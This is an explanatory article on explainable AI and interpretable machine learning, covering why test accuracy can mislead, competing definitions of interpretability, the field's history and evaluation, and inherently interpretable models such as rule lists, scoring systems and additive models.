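# Explainable AI and Interpretable Machine Learning: Definitions, Scope and the Case for Looking Beyond Accuracy

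## Why a good test score may not be enough

Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) and interpretable machine learning (IML), two overlapping fields, try to help people understand what AI models do and why. They study models for medical diagnosis, lending, criminal justice and science, and increasingly the large neural networks behind chatbots. Some build models simple enough for a person to read, while others produce explanations of models that nobody can read. Authors disagree over exactly what the two names cover, but most of the work starts from the observation that a model can score well on a test and still be a bad model to use.

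### Models, training and accuracy

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as a prediction that the applicant will repay or default. Developers choose a family of possible functions, for instance all the settings of a neural network (layers of simple arithmetic units joined by adjustable numbers called weights), and collect past cases with known outcomes. Instead of a person writing the rule that links input to output, a training algorithm searches the family for a function whose predictions come close to those outcomes. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, express the goal as finding a function f with low risk, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where ℓ is the penalty for predicting f(x) when the truth is y, and E is the average over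 the population that supplied the training data.

A model could do well on its training cases simply by memorising them, so developers set some cases aside at random before training begins. These held-out cases are the test set, and accuracy is the share of them that the model gets right. D'Amour and colleagues describe this score as a contract about average performance on future cases from the same population as the training data. The contract does not cover cases from anywhere else. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards institute's guidance on managing AI risk, accordingly recommends that developers use test sets that represent the conditions of expected use.

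Accuracy also doesn't measure how a model arrives at its answers, and often people can't find that out by inspecting the model. A model whose workings people cannot follow is called a black box. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives two causes. The function may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, as deep neural networks tend to be, or its owner may keep it secret. Rudin's chief example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release, and whose calculation needs more than 130 factors. A court or legislature could end the secrecy by ordering the owner to publish the model, but publishing the weights of a large neural network would not help most readers understand it. *How the machine thinks*, an article on opacity in algorithms, adds technical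 illiteracy as a third cause. A model that a statistician reads easily may mean nothing to a person who is denied a loan because of it.

### Two loan models with the same score

Suppose a bank trains two models on its past customers in one city and tests both on 1,000 held-out applicants. Each model predicts correctly for 900 of them. The first relies on whether the applicant has paid earlier bills on time. The second relies on postcode, which works as a stand-in because late payers happen to be concentrated in certain districts of that city.

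Both models score 90% on the 1,000 applicants, so the score gives no reason to choose one over the other. But they can still disagree about individual people. If their mistakes fall on entirely different applicants, they give opposite answers for 200 of the 1,000.

Now the bank opens a branch in a second city. Late payment probably still precedes default there, so the first model should hold up reasonably well. The second model relies on a rule about districts where the new applicants do not live. Suppose 700 of every 1,000 applicants in the new city would repay, and the postcode model approves 700 of the 1,000 on grounds unrelated to repayment. On average, it will correctly approve 490 of the people who would repay (70% of 700) and correctly reject 90 of those who would not (30% of 300). Its accuracy falls from 90% to 58%. The original test could not detect this problem because every applicant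 in it came from the first city.

The postcode rule is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts well in the available data for a reason that will not hold in use. The *Introduction* to Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning gives real examples. A classifier meant to separate wolves from dogs relied on snow in the background of the photographs, and a model for detecting whales relied on artefacts in the audio files, but neither flaw lowered the test score.

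The data is only part of the cause of such faults. D'Amour and colleagues took production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, and trained versions of each that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. The versions had equivalent held-out scores but performed differently on stress tests, which are evaluations designed to probe one particular behaviour, such as performance on a subgroup of patients or on altered images. This happened in all the applications they studied. Because the versions of each system shared the same training data, the data alone cannot explain the differences. The researchers call this problem underspecification, meaning that the training task has many solutions that score equally well and the developer gets an arbitrary one of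 them.

Tests exposed these differences, though, and the researchers recommend testing explicitly for whatever behaviour an application requires. Their result is strong evidence against relying on a single held-out score, but much weaker evidence that anyone needs to understand the model.

### Mismatch and incompleteness

Two papers from the mid-2010s give the standard accounts of why people ask for more than accuracy. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that the usual metrics for scoring models need only the predictions and the true answers. If someone sees an excellent score and still asks for an interpretation, they presumably want something the score does not capture. Lipton argues that this demand arises because the formal objective, predicting well on a test set, does not match the real consequences of using the model.

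A model can score well on a test and still fall short because its objective leaves out some of what people want from it. An employer wants hiring decisions to be productive, ethical and legal, but has no formula for the last two. Police who use a model to decide where to send officers may trust it to forecast crime accurately and still worry that it repeats racial bias in past records or that its forecasts lead to more over-policing.

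A good test score can also mislead because the world changes. Lipton gives the example of credit scores in the United States, which depend partly on a borrower's debt ratio. Borrowers can improve that ratio by asking for a higher credit limit and spending as before, which raises their score without changing their ability to repay. A test set collected before borrowers started doing this would not reveal the problem.

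Lipton infers from people's demand for interpretations that the test score must be missing something. He is wary of the separate claim that an interpretation would supply it. If trust just means confidence that a model will perform well, he points out, then a sufficiently accurate model is already trustworthy and interpretability would serve no purpose.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that a good test score may not be enough when the problem statement is incomplete. Some of what people want from the system is then missing from its formal specification, so developers can neither train for it nor measure it. They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. For example, an estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify that uncertainty and reason with it.

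The loan models show the difference. With a score of 900 out of 1,000, the true accuracy in the first city probably lies between about 88% and 92%. That range reflects uncertainty, which more data reduces. With 100,000 test applicants from the same city, the margin of error would shrink to about a fifth of a percentage point. But the bank would know no more about the second city, because the problem was defined without it.

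Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five scenarios in which incompleteness arises:

- Scientific understanding. A researcher wants knowledge from a model, and there is no complete formal statement of what knowledge is. The best the researcher can do is ask for explanations and try to turn them into knowledge.
- Safety. Engineers cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail, so they can almost never test the whole of it.
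- Ethics. A lender may want a fair classifier but hold an idea of fairness too abstract to encode in full, and some biases come to light only after the system exists.
- Mismatched objectives. The system optimises a proxy for the real goal. A clinical program might aim at controlling cholesterol and ignore whether patients are likely to stick to the treatment.
- Trade-offs between objectives. Privacy and prediction quality can each have a precise definition and still compete, and people may have to settle the balance case by case.

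They argue that in such situations, an explanation is one way to make the effects of the gap visible. They do not think every system needs an explanation, and give postal-code sorting as an example of one that does not.

Lipton's mismatch overlaps heavily with this list. The rest of the argument depends on how many of these gaps people could close without interpretability. Once the bank has thought of the second city, it can test both models on a thousand applicants there without looking inside either. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept the general point, noting that researchers on fairness and privacy have turned some of their criteria into formal definitions and made good progress without interpretability. Their case is strongest when nobody has thought of the second city yet, because a loan officer who can see that a model relies on postcodes has a reason to consider how it would perform there.

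### Fairness, reliability and trust

Several of the things people want beyond accuracy have names that writers use loosely. Fairness, in Doshi-Velez and Kim's short definition, means that a system does not discriminate against protected groups; NIST cautions that people's standards of fairness vary with culture and application. Reliability means keeping up acceptable performance when inputs or conditions change. (NIST's own vocabulary is narrower. It uses "reliability" for performance under given conditions and "robustness" for performance across varied ones.)

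Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system when something is at risk, and trustworthiness is the property of the system that justifies this attitude. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) distinguishes the two because trust also depends on other factors, such as the user's expertise and personality. People can therefore trust a bad system or refuse to use a good one. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the result misuse when trust exceeds trustworthiness and disuse when trust falls short.

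### A short history

People wanted to understand their models before machine learning existed. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) traces the field's roots back more than 200 years to regression, the fitting of simple equations to data. Statisticians usually kept those equations readable because they wanted to learn from them, for example how much drinking alcohol adds to the risk of heart disease. Alan Turing expected machines that learn to be different, writing in 1950 that their teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" (quoted in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Bau, 2024).

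For some decades the problem hardly arose, since many AI programs ran on rules that people had written. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the explanation facility of MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that advised on infections. One of its rules was that if an organism is a gram-negative coccus, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is Neisseria. When MYCIN prompted the doctor for a fact, the doctor could type WHY, and the program printed its current goal and the rule that required the fact. The HOW command traced an intermediate conclusion back to the rules that produced it, or to something the doctor had entered earlier. Printing the rules was an adequate explanation because MYCIN reached its conclusions by applying them.

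Models that learned from data gradually replaced rule-based systems, which were expensive to build and coped badly with real-world complexity. In the 1980s statisticians developed learning methods whose results people could still read, including decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions. Neural networks came back into use in the same decade, and by the 1990s researchers were trying to extract readable rules from them.

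Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, used an algorithm named TREPAN to approximate a trained network with a decision tree. TREPAN queries the network as many times as necessary and fits the tree to the answers. On a set of heart-disease records, the network classified 84.5% of test cases correctly, the extracted tree 81.8%, and a conventional tree trained directly on the records 71.0%. The extracted tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of cases. Across the four data sets, agreement ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%, so even the closest tree differed from its network on about one case in 25.

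In 2012 a deep neural network called AlexNet beat its competitors in a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Bau describes the effect on interpretability research as an earthquake, because developers now had a strong reason to use models that nobody had designed to be readable. Research on explaining such models grew quickly from about 2015.

Explainable AI gained funding and legal weight in 2016. In August, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, invited proposals for a four-year programme. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) set the goal of helping users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, and did much to spread the name XAI. The same year, the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which many researchers read as giving people a right to an explanation of automated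 decisions.

Since then attention has moved to much larger networks, especially the language models behind systems such as ChatGPT, and some researchers doubt that the methods of 2016 will work on them. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that explaining a black box after training is paradoxical, because a model that could be explained completely would not be a black box in the first place. The paper proposes, among other things, that scientific communities verify and certify how AI systems perform instead of trying to explain them after the fact.

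## What "interpretable" and "explainable" mean, and what the field covers

Explaining a black box is paradoxical only if an explanation has to be complete, and researchers have never agreed on what an explanation has to be. They have not agreed on what interpretability means either. Lipton noticed in 2016 that many papers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He reasoned that researchers might share a definition nobody had written down, or the word might be ill-defined and the claims might have a "quasi-scientific character". After reading the literature, he concluded that it was ill-defined. A decade later, Zhong (2026), who proposed *GFGE*, a framework for describing explanation methods, still found no consensus on how interpretability and explainability relate.

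Because of this confusion, a bank that orders an "explainable" loan model could receive either a rule that its officers can read or a neural network with extra software that describes it afterwards. Either supplier could cite reputable sources for its use of the word.

### Three ways of using the two words

Many authors treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) collects definitions from 13 works, including Miller's 2019 statement, "I equate 'interpretability' with 'explainability'". Miller defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. The observer can reach that understanding by hearing an explanation, or because the decision is easy to understand in the first place. Doshi-Velez and Kim start from a dictionary definition and call a system interpretable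 if people can get an explanation or description of it in terms they understand. Because they use "explain" to define "interpret", there is little difference between the two terms.

This usage emphasizes whether a person ends up understanding, but it doesn't separate understanding the model itself from understanding only a description of it, the distinction Rudin cares about most. In Rudin's usage, an interpretable model is restricted in form so that it is useful to someone or obeys what experts know about the domain. A lender might require, for instance, that the predicted risk never falls as missed payments rise. An explanation is a separate model meant to copy most of what a black box does, and it may do so inaccurately. Zschech and colleagues make the same distinction, and their subtitle calls inherently interpretable machine learning "a contrasting paradigm" to post hoc explainable AI.

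Other authors separate what a result means to a person from how the machine produced it. In an April 2021 NIST report, Broniatowski defines interpretation as the ability to relate a model's output to the system's purpose and to its users' goals, values and preferences. He defines explanation as the ability to describe accurately the mechanism that led to the output, often so that someone can improve it. Berente and colleagues draw a similar line in a definition from the same collection. They hold that interpretability depends on the person, so a model may be interpretable to one reader and not to another, while explainability is a property of the algorithm, which at least one person must be able to write down and understand.

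Physicists have used the words nearly the other way round. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define interpretability by a model's structure, as whether a person can understand or approximate its inner workings. They define explainability by the model's scientific content, as whether a person can connect those workings with existing knowledge. On their account, Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable with a different gravitational constant, because its form would be the same. They also think a model generally has to be interpretable to be explainable, since a scientist has to identify something in a model before relating it to physics.

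These usages conflict when applied to the loan model that relies on past bills. Suppose the model approves anyone who paid at least eleven of the last twelve bills on time. Broniatowski would call stating that rule explanation, and would call it interpretation when a loan officer takes a rejection to mean that the applicant would be a risky borrower. Gambhir and colleagues would call reading the rule off the model interpretability, and linking it to what bankers already know about default explainability.

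Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, offer another distinction, in which interpretability gives insight into the data and explainability into the model. They would presumably count discovering that late payment precedes default as interpretability. Yet the interpretability methods they list show how a model generally behaves or why it made a specific decision.

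Authors disagree about whether interpretability implies explainability or the reverse. Some of those Zhong reviewed hold that a model with a transparent mechanism can explain its outputs by default. Others hold that every explainable model is interpretable but that some interpretable models yield no valid explanation. Molnar, whose textbook defines interpretability in almost the same words as Miller, still calls explainability the stronger term because it requires additional context.

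### What the standards bodies say

NIST has not used the two terms consistently. Broniatowski's report argued that interpretability and explainability are distinct requirements for machine-learning systems. Five months later, a second report from NIST (2021) set out four principles for explainable AI. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs. The individual user should be able to understand these explanations, and they should correctly reflect how the system produced the output. The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident. These principles made the user's understanding part of explainability. In its 2023 risk framework, NIST lists "explainable and interpretable" as one characteristic of trustworthy AI.

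The international standards organisations ISO and IEC define explainability broadly. In a technical specification from September 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and choose "explainability" as the umbrella term. They call an AI system explainable if the people it is meant for can understand why it behaves as it does. They add in a note that explainability methods include those that let people form their own interpretations, so a readable model qualifies even if it doesn't generate explanations.

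The draft that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated in March 2025 distinguishes between a rationale and a justification. A rationale is the information on which the system actually based its decision. A justification is information that would be sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not it affected the system. The draft allows an explanation to express either one. Suppose the postcode model rejects an applicant who also has many unpaid bills. Telling the applicant about the bills would count as an explanation under the draft, although the bills played no part in the rejection. Anyone who wants to know what the system actually based its decision on has to ask specifically for the rationale.

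The draft also divides black boxes into closed boxes, from which people can obtain only outputs, and opaque boxes, which even someone with full access cannot understand.

From here on, interpretability means the degree to which a person can understand how or why a model produces its outputs, however they come to understand it, which is close to Miller's usage. Following Rudin's distinction, an inherently interpretable model is one whose form developers have restricted so that people can follow its actual calculation, while a post hoc explanation comes from a separate analysis after training. Explainable AI is research on explaining to people what AI systems do, mostly through post hoc explanations. Interpretable machine learning is research on making machine-learning models understandable, although some authors reserve the name for inherently interpretable models.

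### Levels of transparency

Calling a model inherently interpretable does not specify how much of it a person must be able to understand. Lipton distinguished three levels of model transparency: the whole model, its individual parts, and the training algorithm.

A model is transparent as a whole, a property called simulatability, if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation needed for the prediction in reasonable time. The rule about eleven bills in twelve easily meets this standard. So does a linear model that multiplies five inputs by their weights and adds up the results, but one with 5,000 inputs does not.

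Lipton argued that a model's size matters more to its interpretability than its type. He concluded that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, though people often call decision trees interpretable as a class. A decision tree that applies twelve yes-or-no tests to every applicant, with different tests on every branch, contains 4,095 tests and has 4,096 possible outcomes. A neural network with three inputs, two hidden units and one output has only eleven adjustable numbers, and a patient person with a calculator could work through all of it.

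Lipton also saw that simulatability can be judged by the total size of the model or by the work needed for one prediction. The big tree does badly on the first test, because nobody could keep the whole tree in mind, but well on the second, because the officer can follow a single applicant through it in twelve steps. The objection succeeds against anyone who calls a family of models interpretable at any size. It is much weaker as an argument that small trees are no more interpretable than the deep networks in actual use, which can have billions of weights. Lipton acknowledged that, given the limits of human cognition, disagreement over what counts as a reasonable time might span only several orders of magnitude.

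Someone could do the arithmetic of the small network without knowing what its two hidden units stand for. Decomposability requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. For example, a node in a decision tree might correspond to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". The inputs must be meaningful too, which rules out models with anonymous or heavily engineered features. Atzmueller, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Explainable and interpretable machine learning and data mining* about a very concise model whose feature names describe nothing.

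Even a part of a model that looks meaningful can mislead. Lipton notes that in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system. If frail people are more likely both to get vaccinated and to catch flu, a model without those inputs could make vaccination look harmful. Someone could understand the model correctly and still draw a false conclusion about vaccines.

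Algorithmic transparency concerns training. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for modern deep learning. The linear model with 5,000 inputs has this kind of transparency even though no person could simulate it, so a model can have one kind of transparency without having another. Lipton adds that humans have none of the three kinds.

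Sokol and Vogt (2023) argue in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for understanding. They consider a very large decision tree transparent, because its structure is open to view, but not interpretable until a person or an algorithm extracts a few short rules from it. People also misread trees they can see in full. Sokol and Vogt cite an experiment by Bell and colleagues in which people tended to pick the feature in the top question as the most important, though it isn't necessarily.

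One recent proposal defines interpretability relative to the user. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) treat the formal conditions for interpretability as an open question and propose an answer for a user with a fixed vocabulary of concepts and limited capacity to reason. First, the model must use each concept as the user does, so that enlarging an apple in a picture raises the model's score for "size". Second, its output must depend only on those concepts. If it recognises an apple because the object is small and round, changing the background should make no difference. Third, it may combine concepts only in ways the user can work through, which excludes a rule with a thousand conditions. The proposal gives developers something they can measure, but they still need to find out which concepts their users have and how much those users can handle.

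### How researchers divide up the methods

Most surveys classify methods along the same three dimensions. The most consequential is whether interpretability is built in (also called "intrinsic", "ante-hoc", "glass-box" or "white-box") or post hoc. MYCIN, the rule-based medical program of the 1970s, had built-in interpretability, while extracting a decision tree from a trained neural network is a post hoc method.

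Methods also differ in scope. A global method, such as extracting a decision tree from a neural network, describes how a model behaves in general. A local method gives the reasons for a single output, as MYCIN's HOW command did by tracing a conclusion back to its rules. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that people need global interpretability for doing science or looking for bias, and local interpretability for justifying a particular decision. With only local explanations, a bank might tell a rejected applicant about a missed payment and still not know that its model treats whole districts as bad risks.

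The remaining division is between model-specific and model-agnostic methods. A model-agnostic method needs only to change a model's inputs and observe its outputs, so it works on any type of model, including one whose owner keeps its internals secret. Atzmueller and colleagues consider this essential when software chooses the learning algorithm, because the explanation process should still work if the algorithm changes. A model-specific method uses the structure of one type of model, such as the branches of a tree or the layers of a neural network. Atzmueller and colleagues cite a study in which Grad-CAM, which is specific to neural networks, outperformed the model-agnostic method LIME at explaining networks that label images.

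Sokol and Vogt show that the border between built-in and post hoc explanations is blurred. An algorithm can compare two neighbouring outcomes of a trained decision tree and report what an applicant would have to change to move from one to the other. This explanation is post hoc because the algorithm runs after training, but it is certain to be true of the model because it comes directly from the tree. Sokol and Vogt therefore attach more importance to where an explanation gets its information than to when it is produced. An explanation that draws on the model's own structure and features is truthful, while one that draws on a separate imitation of the model may not be.

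### Three levels of evaluation

Someone has to check whether each method helps people understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained in 2017 that researchers largely relied on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation that differ in who takes part and what they do.

Application-grounded evaluation tests a system with real users doing the real task. To evaluate a system that explains diagnoses, researchers would have doctors make diagnoses with it and measure whether they catch more errors. For a program that gives homework hints, they would measure whether students do better on a later test. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such studies to include human-written explanations as a baseline. Success at this level is strong evidence because the experiments directly test whether the system serves its purpose, but they are expensive and take up experts' time.

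In human-grounded evaluation, people without special training do a simplified task. For example, researchers show participants an explanation and a new input and ask them to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. They can also ask what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Such tests are cheaper, and researchers can control conditions such as time pressure, but the tests measure something narrower. A participant who has learned the postcode rule could predict the postcode model's decisions perfectly without knowing that it will fail in another city.

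Functionally grounded evaluation involves no human participants. Researchers compare methods on a measurable stand-in for interpretability, such as how few inputs a model uses. The comparison is informative only if earlier experiments with people have shown that fewer inputs make a model easier to understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly for types of model already validated in such experiments, for methods that are not yet mature, and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

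### What researchers publish and what practitioners use

In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) measured how far the field has come on definitions and evaluation. They collected 617 papers on explainability and interpretability from three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They say the papers are from 2023 and 2024, but their results also include ICLR 2025. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 20 true-or-false questions about what each paper claimed to do, without judging its quality.

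By this count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution, while only 11% claimed to formally define interpretability or explainability. About 20% emphasised theory, but the theory usually dealt with something peripheral. Experiments on faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation reflects the model's actual calculation, appeared in 56% of papers. User studies appeared in 11%, and 17% proposed a new evaluation metric.

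The survey also shows what the field now works on. The shares can overlap, because a paper may belong to more than one topic.

| Topic | Share of the 617 papers |
|---|---|
| Concept-based explanations, which describe a model in terms of ideas such as "striped" | 31% |
| Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network | 19% |
| Feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in an output | 18% |
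| Data attribution, which traces outputs back to training examples | under 3% |

Mechanistic interpretability's share of the relevant papers grew at all three conferences from one year to the next, from 18% to 23% at NeurIPS, 8% to 17% at ICML and 20% to 30% at ICLR. Applications to images appeared in 46% of papers, to text in 26% and to speech in less than 1%.

To check the language model, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with it on 88% of them. With so small a sample, the true agreement rate could be anywhere between about 70% and 96%. The 77% figure for new methods would still be high if the model had made a fair number of mistakes. The 11% figures are less reliable, since an error rate of 12% is larger than the shares being measured. However, the share of papers with user studies stayed between 9% and 11% at all six meetings. In a further check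 on two 2025 conferences, one on computer vision and one on language processing, 19% and 20% of papers had user studies, but only 0% and 4% had formal definitions. None of these venues specialises in human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

The same researchers surveyed people who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Of the 43 who responded, they excluded nine who had used only inherently interpretable models, because most of the questions concerned post hoc methods. That left 34, of whom 24 worked in academia and only six in industry.

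Their practice looks quite different from the conference papers. Feature attribution was by far the most popular approach, with 24 users naming 16 techniques, while only four people had used mechanistic interpretability. Half or more wanted to understand patterns in data, increase trust or debug a model, and three mentioned complying with regulations. Eighteen chose their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and 10 because it was backed by rigorous research.

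Respondents checked explanations haphazardly. Fifteen compared them with expert knowledge, 12 used a quantitative metric and four ran a user study. Eight did not evaluate correctness, and five of them assumed the explanations were right because they matched expectations. This is a poor test, because an explanation that matches expectations can hide a model's reliance on a shortcut. Fifteen respondents did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and just as many struggled to understand the results or explain them to end users. Thirteen had trouble fitting the methods into their workflow.

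Even so, 15 of the 34 said the methods had helped significantly, and another 11 said they had helped moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn of selection bias, since people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. They also cite earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood. All nine people who had used only inherently interpretable models reported significant or moderate help, but the same bias applies to them and the group is very small.

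Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude from the two surveys that the field has developed methods before deciding what they are for. They ask researchers to define their goal precisely, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness, name a concrete use and evaluate the explanation with its intended users. They also want researchers to treat automated metrics as hypotheses and check them against how well people perform a particular task, which would connect Doshi-Velez and Kim's levels of evaluation. They criticize methods that promise to help users or other stakeholders, but exempt research that studies the inside of models for scientific understanding.

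One objection is that deep learning also advanced through trial and error long before anyone had a theory of it. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that everyone could see deep learning's progress in its improving predictive performance, while explainability research has no such clear signal. The survey of papers supports their claim that authors rarely define their terms or test explanations on people. Their claim that explanations rarely influence real work has weaker support, because most of the practitioners they surveyed reported a benefit, and that survey did not measure whether it was real.

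## The case for building models people can understand

Someone who can't tell whether an explanation is right can instead use a model that needs no separate explanation. The best-known advocates of this approach are Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research, who has developed readable models for medical data. Rudin argues that when people could lose their liberty or their health because of a decision, they should be able to read the calculation of the model used to make it. This lets a judge check the result and a defendant dispute the rule.

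This position does not cover every use of machine learning. In *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) exempt low-stakes uses such as advertising, and tasks where a person can correct the output, such as outlining the chambers of the heart on a scan. They do not exempt self-driving cars, however reliable, because after a crash someone has to find out what went wrong. Rudin also claims that a readable model is usually as accurate as a black box. If so, the main reason for preferring a black box disappears. Even where a readable model is less accurate, a court or hospital could decide that being able to check it is worth slightly worse predictions.

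Training such a model means minimising two things together:

average error on past cases + C × (penalty for being hard to interpret)

The constant C sets how much accuracy the developer would give up for a more readable model. The developer can also rule out some models, for instance by allowing only decision trees. The choice of penalty depends on the data. For a table of patient records, it usually counts the terms in the model. A similar count would not work for photos, because a classifier that looked at only five pixels would be no easier to understand.

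### Rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then statements in which the first one that fits a case decides it. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, introduced an algorithm called CORELS that learns such lists. From records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, it produced this model of whether someone will be arrested again within two years:

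- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The model predicts no arrest for a 30-year-old woman with three prior offences, but predicts an arrest if she has four. Its first rule counts a young man's sex against him, and anyone who thinks a court should not do this can see that the rule does.

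CORELS searches for the rule list with the lowest value of R = ℓ + λK, where ℓ is the share of training cases the list gets wrong, K is the number of rules (not counting the final default), and λ is the penalty per rule. With λ = 0.005, an extra rule has to cut the error by at least half a percentage point to offset its penalty. Suppose a three-rule list gets 33.5% of cases wrong and a ten-rule list gets 31% wrong. The short list scores 0.335 + 0.015 = 0.350, which is better than the long list's 0.310 + 0.050 = 0.360.

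Older algorithms for building trees and lists are greedy, meaning they pick the best condition at each step without searching for the best combination overall. As a result, they might use 200 conditions where Rudin estimates five would do. CORELS instead proves that no list is better than the one it returns. It can't do this by trying every list, because even 122 candidate conditions, the number in one of the Florida experiments, allow almost 25 billion lists of five rules.

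CORELS saves work because later rules cannot undo the mistakes of earlier ones, so no list can score lower than the errors of its opening rules plus the penalty for those rules. Suppose the best list so far scores 0.350, and a pair of opening rules already misclassifies 34.5% of all cases. Any list starting with that pair will score at least 0.345 plus a penalty of 0.010, or 0.355, so CORELS discards every list that starts with it. Rudin reports that the whole search took less than a minute on the Florida data. The proof covers only the training data and the candidate conditions that the developer supplied, so it does not show how well the list will do on new people.

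Angelino and colleagues divided the data into ten parts and tested rule lists on each part after training them on the other nine. The lists averaged 66.5% accuracy. COMPAS, the proprietary tool with more than 130 inputs, averaged 66.0% when a medium or high risk score counted as a prediction of arrest. The gap is much smaller than the standard deviation across the ten parts, which was nearly two percentage points. The ten training runs produced close variants of the printed list, some with slightly different age bands and some with a fourth rule.

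Both tools were wrong about one person in three. The experiment is good evidence that the extra inputs COMPAS uses did not make it more accurate in Broward County, but it doesn't justify using three rules to decide who stays in jail. Angelino and colleagues warn against using the lists to make policy, because the lists predict arrests without identifying what causes them.

A long logical model can still give short reasons for a single decision, as a large decision tree can. Rudin describes a lender whose model denies a loan if any one of hundreds of conditions holds. A rejected client needs to see only the condition that applied.

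### Scoring systems

A scoring system assigns whole-number points to a few facts about a person and converts the total into a risk. People made these by hand long before machine learning. A 1928 system for predicting parole violations gave points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Doctors have since developed hundreds of scoring systems, which are often small enough to memorise.

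An algorithm called RiskSLIM learns the points from data. Rudin gives one of its models, which estimates the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested within three years:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Prior arrests above a second, higher threshold | +1 |
| Any prior arrest under a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

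A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2, which means a 73.1% risk of arrest. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 1 − 1 = 0, which means a 26.9% risk. Risk equals 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)), so each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7. Because the two people differ only in age, anyone can see that age accounts for the whole difference in risk.

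To choose the points, RiskSLIM minimises

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)) + λ × (number of facts with non-zero points)

Here n is the number of past cases, sᵢ is the score of person i, and yᵢ is 1 if that person was arrested again and −1 if not. The first term is large when people with high scores are not arrested again or people with low scores are. The points must be whole numbers from −10 to 10, which makes the problem much harder. Even ten candidate facts give 21¹⁰ possible combinations of points, about 17 trillion. Fitting an ordinary regression and rounding the results is quick, but Rudin says it tends to give inaccurate models. One of her medical collaborators had spent months trying to find the best points by hand. RiskSLIM can find the best points, or nearly the best, within minutes for any number of past cases, as long as the number of candidate facts is moderate.

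### Generalized additive models

In that scoring system a person's risk drops abruptly on their 25th birthday. A generalized additive model can replace such steps with curves. Its form is

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + ... + fₙ(xₙ)

where E[y] is the expected outcome for someone with inputs x₁ to xₙ, b is a baseline, and each f is a curve for one input. The function g puts the outcome on a scale where adding makes sense. For a yes-or-no outcome it is usually the logarithm of the odds.

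Suppose a bank's model has a baseline of 1.5, and an applicant's three missed payments contribute −1.2 while four years in the same job contribute +0.3. The total is 0.6, which corresponds to a 65% chance of repayment. The bank can plot each factor's contribution as a curve and read off what any number of missed payments contributes. Caruana used curves like these to spot a dangerous pattern in a model of pneumonia risk.

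Statisticians have used additive models since 1986. According to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), researchers including Caruana added curves for pairs of inputs in 2013, and the explainable boosting machine made curves for single inputs and for pairs efficient to learn in 2019.

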